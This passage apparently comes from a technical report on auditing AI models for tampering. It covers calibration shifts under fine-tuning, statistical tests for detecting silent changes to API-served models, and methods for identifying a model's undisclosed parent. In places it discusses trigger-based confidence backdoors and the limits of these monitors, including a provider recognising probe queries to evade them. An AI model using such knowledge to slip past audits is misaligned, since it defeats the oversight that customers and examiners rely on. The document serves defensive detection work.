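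Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less confident. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that LoRA training on Arabic spread the probabilities of Qwen3-4B-Instruct more widely in every language tested, with almost no gain in accuracy.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) is the broadest study of this instability. It covers 216 combinations of 12 confidence scores, three datasets and six models, all under ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The study measures how well confidence ranks a model's outputs by quality, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. It uses this measure instead of ECE because translations and free-form answers can be partly right. A model can become overconfident without any change in this measure, as long as its better answers still get higher confidence.

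The ranking got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and the change was statistically significant for 43 of the losses and 47 of the gains. The split is nearly even partly because of how the study counts losses. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, rise when a model is less sure. The study counts a fall in their result as a loss, even though for entropy a fall means that low values have become a better guide to quality. For the average token probability, which needs no such correction, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and four of the five losses were on grade-school mathematics. Fine-tuning did not always change the ranking in the same direction, but its effect was more consistent than the overall totals suggest.

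Variation within a single recipe is a bigger problem for an examiner. The result could drop by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For Llama 3.1 8B on translation, the average token probability gained a mean of 0.092 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.107, so a single run could easily have shown a loss. Some of the change from before to after training may also reflect the model learning what the task was. Between the first epoch and the last, 110 combinations got worse, but only two significantly.

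### Training that restores calibration

A supplier, or a careful developer, can also train a model to be well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues used 3,000 multiple-choice questions to fine-tune four models that were poorly calibrated after preference training. The models' ECEs fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly in all four. ECE also fell by 43% to 83% on a science test that wasn't part of the training.

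Simpler methods have some of the same effect. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities, which leaves its preferred answers unchanged. It cut the ECE of a Llama-3.1 model from 0.195 to 0.113. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that a small change to the fine-tuning targets lowered calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy.

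In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, such as a bell curve. Training typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size, and the models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. The study is only indirect evidence, because it uses "calibration" to mean matching a requested distribution and doesn't test whether confidence matches correctness. But it shows that fairly light training can change a model's output probabilities well beyond the training examples. Some of the models also got worse at arithmetic, which a benchmark could detect.

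Normal calibration is therefore no evidence that a model is unaltered, or even that it is good. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero. Comparing confidence question by question would reveal more than comparing two ECEs, because models with the same ECE can be confident about different answers.

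Neither comparison is likely to reveal the kind of backdoor described in *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), which is meant to distort a model's confidence only when a trigger is present while leaving its answers unchanged.

### The missing test against clean fine-tunes

No published study appears to have tested whether calibration can distinguish tampered models from matched clean fine-tunes, so its detection and false positive rates are unknown.

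The closest studies measure something other than calibration. *CANARY* (2026) compares harmful fine-tunes with benign ones using the models' internal activations. Kaplan used clean controls to measure changes in behaviour, and "calibrated" in that paper's title refers to the measuring instrument. *ConfGuard* (2025) detects a backdoor's output with an average success rate above 98%, but only after the trigger has activated the backdoor.

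Until someone runs the test, an insurer that finds a calibration shift outside the range of its controls should ask the supplier about preference training, the number of epochs and the data. Researchers may be able to run the test without training new models, because Hughes and colleagues built a clean control for every configuration of their backdoored models. Measuring the ECE of both groups on the same questions would give a first estimate of how well calibration separates them.

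## Checking whether a model served over an API has changed

A provider can change the model behind an API at any time, so findings from March may no longer hold in June. Suppose the insurer has examined its model's files and now pays a hosting company to run them. To check that the company still serves the same model, the insurer can compare the API's current answers with answers it recorded earlier, or with those of a trusted copy it runs itself.

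A recording of the API's earlier answers is good for detecting small changes, because much the same hardware and software probably produced the old and new answers. But it can't reveal a change that the provider made before the recording. A trusted copy of the model can reveal such a change, although its outputs differ slightly from the API's even when the model is the same, for reasons such as rounding.

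This task is easier in one respect than judging a declared adaptation, because the provider has promised not to change the model. The examiner therefore has no legitimate training to allow for and doesn't need a matched clean fine-tune. The examiner also doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger. Training usually alters a model's probabilities slightly even on unrelated prompts, so a sensitive test may detect an added backdoor without activating it.

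### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest test uses a one-letter prompt and a one-token reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe it as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times and save the log-probabilities that the API returns for the likeliest first tokens of the reply. Do the same again later.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
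3. Average each token's log-probability over the earlier responses, and separately over the later ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens.
5. Shuffle the earlier and later responses together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

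With $\bar a_i$ for the average log-probability of token $i$, and $n$ tokens in all, the statistic in step 4 is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{earlier}} - \bar a_i^{\text{later}}\right|$$

The averages are necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, for example when the server processes other customers' requests at the same time.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three responses from each date.

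| Response | "Hello", earlier | "The", earlier | "Hello", later | "The", later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.24 | −0.62 | −1.04 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.16 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 and 0.20, so $S$ is 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an $S$ as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three responses per date, the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however large the change. With five per date the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, and with ten it is about 0.00001.

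### The TinyChange comparison

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies on between 1 and 512 ordinary chat conversations, with LoRA or by training all the weights. In other copies, they set some weights to zero or added random noise. They also mixed the test prompts with other requests to imitate a busy server.

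One study compared log-probability tracking with two methods that need only a model's text output. The first measures how far accuracy has shifted on each of 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU. The second, Model Equality Testing, compares longer replies to 25 prompts. Every test used ten replies per prompt from each model.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Tokens per test | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
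| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | about 49,000 | $146 |

The yearly costs are for one reply per prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Ten replies per prompt every hour would cost ten times as much with each method, which for log-probability tracking is still only about $1.40 a year.

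The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so these AUROCs don't establish that tracking is more accurate. A paired comparison would be more informative, but Chauvin and colleagues don't report one. Their experiment with removed weights is better evidence that tracking is more sensitive. Tracking reached an AUROC of 0.9 with 0.1% or less of the weights removed, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

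LoRA changes were hard for every method to detect, probably because they were so small. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as a single step of full fine-tuning. Both used the same very low learning rate. Developers often use a rate at least a hundred times higher for LoRA, so real LoRA changes may be easier to detect. Tracking could still miss a light LoRA fine-tune.

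### Monitoring live services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24. Because they could not know when a provider had really changed something, they set a strict threshold, reporting a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they would not have reported the change in the invented example. They could also have missed a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

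The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the published weights stay the same. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer. No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the false positive rate is unknown. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

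Many services can't be monitored this way because they don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 returned them. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive.

### Model Equality Testing

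When an API returns only text, the examiner can compare a collection of its replies with a collection from the reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by lining up two replies to the same prompt and counting the positions where they have the same token or character. Let $k$ be the share of positions that match, $r$ and $r'$ two replies from the reference, and $a$ and $a'$ two from the API. The distance between the two models is

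$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,a)]$$

If the models are the same, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, and $D$ is zero apart from noise. Suppose two reference replies match at 40% of positions on average, two API replies at 60%, and a reference reply and an API reply at 36%. Then $D$ is 0.40 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.28. The API's replies also vary less than the reference replies do. A permutation test or a null test shows how large $D$ can be by chance.

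Gao and colleagues tested this on quantized models and on models with watermarks (statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written). With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. The test also detected 42 steps of fine-tuning in Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Many of the changes in TinyChange were smaller, which helps explain the test's lower accuracy there.

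In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They treated two standard levels of numerical precision as acceptable and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Endpoints from the company Perplexity failed every time. On one set of prompts, the outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Together.ai, which Gao's coauthor Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it openly used quantization.

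Zhang and colleagues used the same test as a second check on the shadow APIs they studied, and its results broadly agreed with those from fingerprinting. They warn that passing the test doesn't prove an API is serving the model faithfully, since the test covers only the replies that the examiner collected.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

A more sensitive text-only test uses prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. If the raw scores of the two tokens differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $T$, the model picks the first with probability

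$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, $p$ is 0.5 at any temperature. If a small change to the weights raises the first token's score by 0.01, $p$ rises only to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, and an examiner would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, $p$ jumps to 0.99995, so a model that gave each of two answers about half the time now almost always gives the same one.

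One reply provides $p(1-p)/T^2$ of information about $\delta$. As the temperature approaches zero, this grows without limit for prompts that produce a tie and shrinks to zero for all others. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for models with many tokens. In theory, exact ties should almost never occur, but in practice limited numerical precision and fluctuations on a busy server produce many near-ties.

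To find border inputs, the examiner sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The examiner then collects 50 replies to each as a record. Later checks use five border inputs with three replies each.

The method averages the shift in answer frequencies over the five prompts, because checking each prompt for a missing answer would cause too many false alarms with only three replies per prompt. If a prompt's two answers are still tied, meaning equally frequent, its three replies will all match a quarter of the time, and this will happen to at least one of the five prompts in about three checks out of four. If all five ties break, the replies to each prompt will match. With unbroken ties, this would happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

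On an extended version of TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost. In this comparison, the algebra questions detected fine-tuning less well than Model Equality Testing, the reverse of the earlier result. The two comparisons used different models, settings and sizes of change, so an examiner shouldn't rely on the algebra questions' earlier score of 0.878.

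Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input at 102 of 131 live endpoints, although a few of these endpoints required extra reasoning tokens for every query. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of these, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters, a change it had announced publicly.

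### False alarms from frequent checks and honest settings

An examiner who tests an unchanged model every hour at the 5% level will get about 438 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this with a statistical method designed for continuous monitoring, which accumulates evidence across checks and reports a change only when the total crosses a threshold. Each check compares 800 very short replies with a fixed record, so gradual changes can add up. In trials, the system detected a new model version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

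When the reference is a local copy, the examiner also has to allow for undocumented settings that honest providers choose, such as a default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message), a different temperature or a penalty for repeated words. *API-TAIL* finds the temperature at which the replies as a whole are most typical of the local copy, then counts those that are still more surprising than expected by over three standard deviations. It sets the threshold by running the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

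The method is meant to catch providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. On 26 honest endpoints, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. The other three settings all involved the previous release of the same Qwen model, and in one of them the chance was zero.

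TokenRhythm adjusted Model Equality Testing to allow for the same honest configurations. The adjusted test detected none of the substitutions in the main comparison, where a substitute model answered 10% of the requests. It used only two replies per prompt, but a separate check with ten also detected nothing, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. Some of the 11 endpoints that Gao and colleagues flagged may therefore have been running Meta's weights with different settings.

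*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual queries and send them to the genuine model. An hourly request containing only "x" is easy to recognise, so the insurer should also test with realistic claims questions from a private probe set.

### Innocent faults and unauthorised instructions

All these tests detect changes in output, whatever the cause. In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 for a month. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), states that the company never intentionally degrades quality because of demand. Chauvin and colleagues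 cite the bugs as a reason for outside monitoring, since they went undetected for weeks and affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

A short test could have missed such a fault. If each request had a 16% chance of being affected, a test of ten requests would have missed the fault 17% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would have missed the fault 90% of the time. An examiner who detected the fault would have seen an unannounced change in the model's behaviour and might have suspected tampering.

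Hardware can have the same effect. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The month before, nearly every check of one model at DeepInfra registered a change, while the developer's own endpoint for that model remained stable. An alarm is little evidence of a deliberate change when the endpoint is that unstable.

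A change can also occur outside the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected, so monitoring only the API would not have revealed these changes. The company's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop from the instruction to keep answers short.

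Unapproved edits to a model's instructions can also change its behaviour. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to the system prompt of the company's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that users found the instruction in the prompt, which was public, and the company then removed it. In May, someone evaded the company's review process and changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and television, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

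Both changes altered Grok's prompts and left its weights untouched, so no comparison of the weight files could have detected them. A test of replies could have, but only through the version of Grok on X, where the altered prompts were in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes a third incident, in July, when an update restored outdated instructions for 16 hours and Grok posted antisemitic messages.

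### Following up an alarm

After an alarm, the insurer should repeat the test to see whether the change persists, then check the provider's change log and ask the provider what happened. If other companies serve the same model, the insurer can test their versions too. A shift at only one company suggests a cause specific to that company, though the cause may not be benign.

The insurer can also test possible explanations by quantizing its copy of the model, changing the system prompt or adjusting the temperature, and seeing which version produces replies like the new ones. If an 8-bit copy matches closely, quantization is a likely explanation. If none of these ordinary changes fits, the provider may have altered the weights or substituted another model, and the insurer should repeat its benchmark, perplexity and calibration tests on the API as far as its access allows. Finding out which model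 the provider is now serving requires different methods.

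## Identifying the parent of a model whose base is undisclosed

Every comparison described so far requires the examiner to know the suspect model's parent, both to use as a reference and to train a matched clean fine-tune. If the supplier names no base model, or names one the examiner doubts, the examiner has to identify the parent first. Comparing the suspect with the wrong parent will produce differences that the examiner could easily mistake for tampering.

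File details such as the model's size and tokenizer narrow the search but can mislead. For example, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that matching on tokenizer family and number of parameters leads to the wrong parent, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. An examiner who used that model as the reference would attribute all the mathematics training to the supplier.

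A provenance test checks whether one model descends from another. Fine-tuning should not affect its result but should affect that of a tampering test, so a method that is good at one task is often bad at the other. For example, Model Equality Testing can often detect 42 steps of fine-tuning, but when *SoK* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used it to match fine-tuned models to their parents, its AUROC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Passing a provenance test is not evidence that a model is safe, since a backdoored fine-tune of Qwen still descends from Qwen.

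### Matching next tokens

The test that Nikolić and colleagues developed needs only one token of text per prompt:

1. Write a few thousand unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to predict, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Collect the most likely next token from the suspect, from every candidate parent and from a set of control models.
3. For each candidate and control, calculate the share of sentences on which its token matches the suspect's.
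4. Find the model with the highest share. If it is a control, stop, because the test has found no parent.
5. Otherwise, test whether its share is significantly higher than every other model's. Name it as the parent only if it beats them all.

The control models in this test are independently developed models that could not be the suspect's parent, rather than clean fine-tunes. They show how often unrelated models agree by coincidence. On random prompts, pairs of small pretrained models in the study chose the same token 33% of the time on average, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 did so 64% of the time. Because such agreement is common, no fixed match rate can prove descent.

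For two models with match rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ on $T$ sentences, a standard test of the difference uses

$$z = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the two rates. Suppose that the insurer's supplier had named no base, and that the insurer got these invented results from 1,000 sentences:

| Model | Role | Match with the suspect |
|---|---|---|
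| A | Candidate parent | 56% |
| B | Candidate parent | 53% |
| C | Control | 38% |
| D | Control | 33% |

Model A clearly beats the two controls, with $z$ above 8 for both. Against model B, $z$ is only 1.35 and the p-value is 0.09. To allow for three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The p-value for B is more than any of these limits, so the insurer can't name a parent yet. If the rates stayed the same with 3,000 sentences, $z$ would be 2.33 and the p-value 0.01, and the insurer could name A.

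Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than about 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct (precision), and it found the parents of 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). When the examiner already suspected a particular parent, precision was close to 100%. For many of the smaller models, the researchers had to infer the true parent from names, descriptions or similar weights, so some of the parents they treated as correct may be wrong.

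Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With more data, the test also detects slight similarities between models that are not parent and child. A significant result shows that one model is more similar to the suspect than another is, but doesn't show why.

Badly chosen controls do more damage. When the researchers used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. If the suspect writes code and the controls don't, any other coding model will look like its parent. Controls that secretly descend from the true parent cause the opposite error, because they match the suspect so well that the parent no longer stands out. The insurer should include other models trained on legal or financial text among its controls.

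Better prompts can reduce the number of queries. To select each prompt, the researchers drew 64 candidates at random and kept the one that best separated the known models. With 500 prompts selected this way, the test was about as accurate as with 3,000 random ones.

### Tests based on answers and likely tokens

A chat template can ruin a comparison of next tokens, because a model that receives an unfinished sentence as a user's message may reply to it instead of continuing it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured this effect on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with up to 14 billion parameters. When every model received raw text, the match rate separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.988. When each model received prompts in its recommended format, usually a chat template, the AUROC fell to 0.556. Both figures leave out the comparison against controls,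 so they don't show how well the complete test would do. The insurer can avoid the problem by running its files on raw text, but a customer of a chat API usually can't.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, tests whether a suspect model repeats a candidate parent's unusual mistakes on multiple-choice questions, which would suggest that the suspect may derive from the candidate. The examiner gives the candidate 3,000 questions from MMLU, each with the answer options in four orders, and keeps those on which the candidate consistently prefers the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. The suspect then answers the best 40 of these questions in all four orders. Its score is the share of its 160 answers that match the candidate's.

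Stemma's AUROC was 0.967. It recognised 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of unrelated ones. It was more accurate on a separate set of models running with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings. The questions had to be chosen carefully, because 40 random ones gave an AUROC of only 0.751. However, the study counted any two models from the same lineage as related, including two fine-tunes of one base, so a high score points to a lineage but not necessarily to the parent. The examiner also needs the candidate's token probabilities, which rules out many closed models as candidates.

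TokenPrint compares two models' most likely next tokens on 250 fixed prompts. For each prompt, it takes the top 20 tokens from each model and divides the number they share by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. If 12 tokens are on both lists, the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. Most of the study's results come from a layer near the end of the model, but the final output worked better, with an AUROC of 0.90 for recognising models of the same lineage among 32 models. The AUROC was 0.87 with only the top five tokens, which some APIs return.

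Other tests use the fact that language models are bad at being random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number, colour or city, in four languages, usually 30 times each. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max said 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly said 47. Bruckner compared the models' answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1:

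$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour identified the correct family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. That is accurate enough to suggest candidates but not to choose one with confidence. The survey cost about $34 in total.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Parikh built a profile of each of 94 models by asking it 96 such questions, mostly eight times each. Given a set of new answers, the method picks the model most likely to have produced them. It estimates the chance that a model gives a particular answer to a question as

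$$\hat p = \frac{k + 0.1}{K + 0.1\,V}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model gave that answer in its profile, $K$ is the total number of its recorded answers to the question, and $V$ is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. The method adds up the logarithms of these estimates over the new answers and picks the model with the highest total. The 0.1 keeps a single unseen answer from ruling a model out. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" seven times out of eight, another answered it zero times out of eight, and $V$ is 11. The estimated probability of a new "petrichor" is 7.1/9.1 under the first model and 0.1/9.1 under the second, which is 71 times lower.

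From forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. The method always returns one of the models it has profiled, even when the true model isn't among them. Parikh has not tested a way for it to return "none of these".

The table summarises the results. The accuracy figures are not comparable, because the tests answer different questions.

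| Test | Needed from the suspect | Models tested | Task and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token matching, Nikolić and colleagues | One token for each of 3,000 prompts, or 500 selected ones | Over 600 | Naming the parent: 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Stemma, Zhang and colleagues | 160 multiple-choice answers | 56 | Recognising a shared lineage: AUROC 0.967 |
| TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues | Top 5 to 20 tokens for each of 250 prompts | 32 | Recognising a shared lineage: AUROC 0.87–0.90 |
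| Single-token distributions, Bruckner | Up to 1,200 one-word answers | 165 | Naming the family: 59.5% |
| Forty Questions, Parikh | 40 one-word answers | 94 | Naming a model already profiled: 92.5% |

Forty Questions reports the most impressive figure, 92.5%, from the fewest answers, but that figure measures recognition of previously seen models. A fine-tune from an unknown supplier won't be among them, and the figure doesn't show how often the nearest match to such a model would be its parent. Stemma has the best evidence for a customer who has only a chat API. An examiner who has the model's files can also use raw next-token matching.

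### A mislabelled endpoint and Palmyra X5

Parikh also applied the forty-question method, with all 96 questions, to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter. For 92 of them, it identified the advertised model. One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled those of Gemma 4 31B. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 models as a match.

Billing records provided separate evidence, because token counts depend on a model's tokenizer. For three messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as providers serving Gemma, while other Maverick endpoints charged for 15, 40 and 21. Two of its three replies also identified the model as Gemma. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter. Together, the answers, billing and self-identification make a much stronger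 case for Gemma than a nearest match alone.

Another mismatch probably had an innocent explanation. One provider's Kimi K2.5 endpoint looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other providers' K2.5 endpoints once Parikh turned off their reasoning. An examiner should therefore profile a reasoning model with reasoning on and off before concluding that a provider has swapped it for another model.

The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model. On Parikh's questions, Palmyra X5's nearest match was Qwen3 235B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen matched more closely than the next candidate by 2.3 log units per question, a factor of about ten, and its own nearest match was Palmyra X5. Bruckner had found the same pair with different questions. The divergence between the two models was 0.141, about the same as the median divergence between two halves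 of one model's answers, 0.140.

The two studies make it very likely that these models give unusually similar short answers. Parikh says this doesn't prove one derives from the other. Writer could have started from Qwen's weights, but training on Qwen's answers or on much the same data might also produce a strong resemblance. Palmyra's answers may also reflect hidden instructions, since OpenRouter billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question, compared with 12 on GPT-4o. Writer has named GLM-5.2 as the base of X5's successor, Palmyra x6, but that doesn't show where X5 came from. An examiner auditing X5 could reasonably try the Qwen model as a reference, but should report the parent as unconfirmed until Writer names it or allows a comparison of the weights.

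### Tests that use the model's internals

An examiner who has the model's files can look for inherited structure inside it. REEF compares activations. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The examiner uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a sentence saying that parallel lines "never" intersect and another saying that they "always" do. AttnDiff measures how the changed word alters the attention pattern in each part of the model and reduces each alteration to three numbers.

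Both methods then use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, the examiner makes a table of how similar its internal responses to every two prompts are, and adjusts the table to remove average effects. If $\bar K$ and $\bar K'$ are the two models' adjusted tables, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(\bar K \bar K')}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(\bar K \bar K)\,\text{tr}(\bar K' \bar K')}}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same pattern. The tables have one row per prompt or prompt pair, whatever the size of the model, so the method can compare models with different numbers of layers.

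These signals survive a lot of further training. Llemma-7B descends from Llama-2-7B, with 700 billion tokens of additional training. Comparing their weights directly gave a similarity of only 0.505, whereas lighter fine-tunes scored over 0.99. For the same pair, REEF still gave 0.996 and AttnDiff 0.986, while AttnDiff scored unrelated model families below 0.22. For models made by combining the weights of other models, REEF scored 0.937 to 0.964 against three of the parents, and AttnDiff scored 0.956 to nearly 1.

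High scores for true descendants are useful only if unrelated models score clearly lower. LeaFBench, the benchmark that Shao and colleagues built, checks both. It contains 149 versions of seven base models and covers 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging and changes of system prompt. The researchers ran eight methods on it:

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs found at a 1% false positive rate |
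|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the model's weights would respond to training | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies to specially optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Collections of replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
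| LLMmap | Replies to a few chosen questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | Average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The two weight-based methods were clearly the best. REEF had an AUROC of 0.986 on models fine-tuned with LoRA or similar methods, but only 0.843 on models with general fine-tuning and 0.851 on quantized ones. Its near-perfect similarity scores in the AttnDiff study therefore make it look more reliable than it is. The weight-based methods may have done better here than the direct comparison did on Llemma partly because few fine-tunes use hundreds of billions of tokens.

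On LeaFBench, all four methods that used only replies did badly. LeaFBench predates the 2026 tests, so its results don't cover whether they would do better on the same models. On Stemma's own benchmark, Stemma scored 0.967 and LLMmap scored 0.665. None of these results measures how well a test would work against a supplier trying to defeat it.

### False matches from shared data and distillation

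Models can resemble each other without sharing any weights. The Pythia models, a research series of different sizes, were trained on the same data but started from separate random weights. Wu and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.48 between them, compared with 0.39 between three fine-tuned models and their true bases. After subtracting the overlap that remained when the two models answered different prompts, the figures were 0.35 for the Pythia models and 0.33 for the fine-tuned ones. An examiner who took a score typical of fine-tuned models as proof of descent would wrongly conclude that one Pythia model came from another.

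Each of those averages comes from only three pairs, but models from other projects showed the same effect. Cerebras-GPT comes from a different company than Pythia and has a different tokenizer, but it was trained on the same collection of text. Its corrected overlap with Pythia on the final output averaged 0.35, against 0.15 for models with no known connection. Two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25 after less than 1% of their training. At that point, the correct answer was among the most likely tokens for only 2% of factual prompts, so the models can't have looked alike simply because they could recall the same facts.

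Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also make the parent harder to identify. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. For all five of these models that were tested, TokenPrint ranked the true base among the top two candidates, but it ranked the base first only once. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the top match was a 32-billion-parameter model also trained on R1's answers, with an overlap of 0.47 against 0.46 for the true base. In two other cases, the top match was the chat version of the true base.

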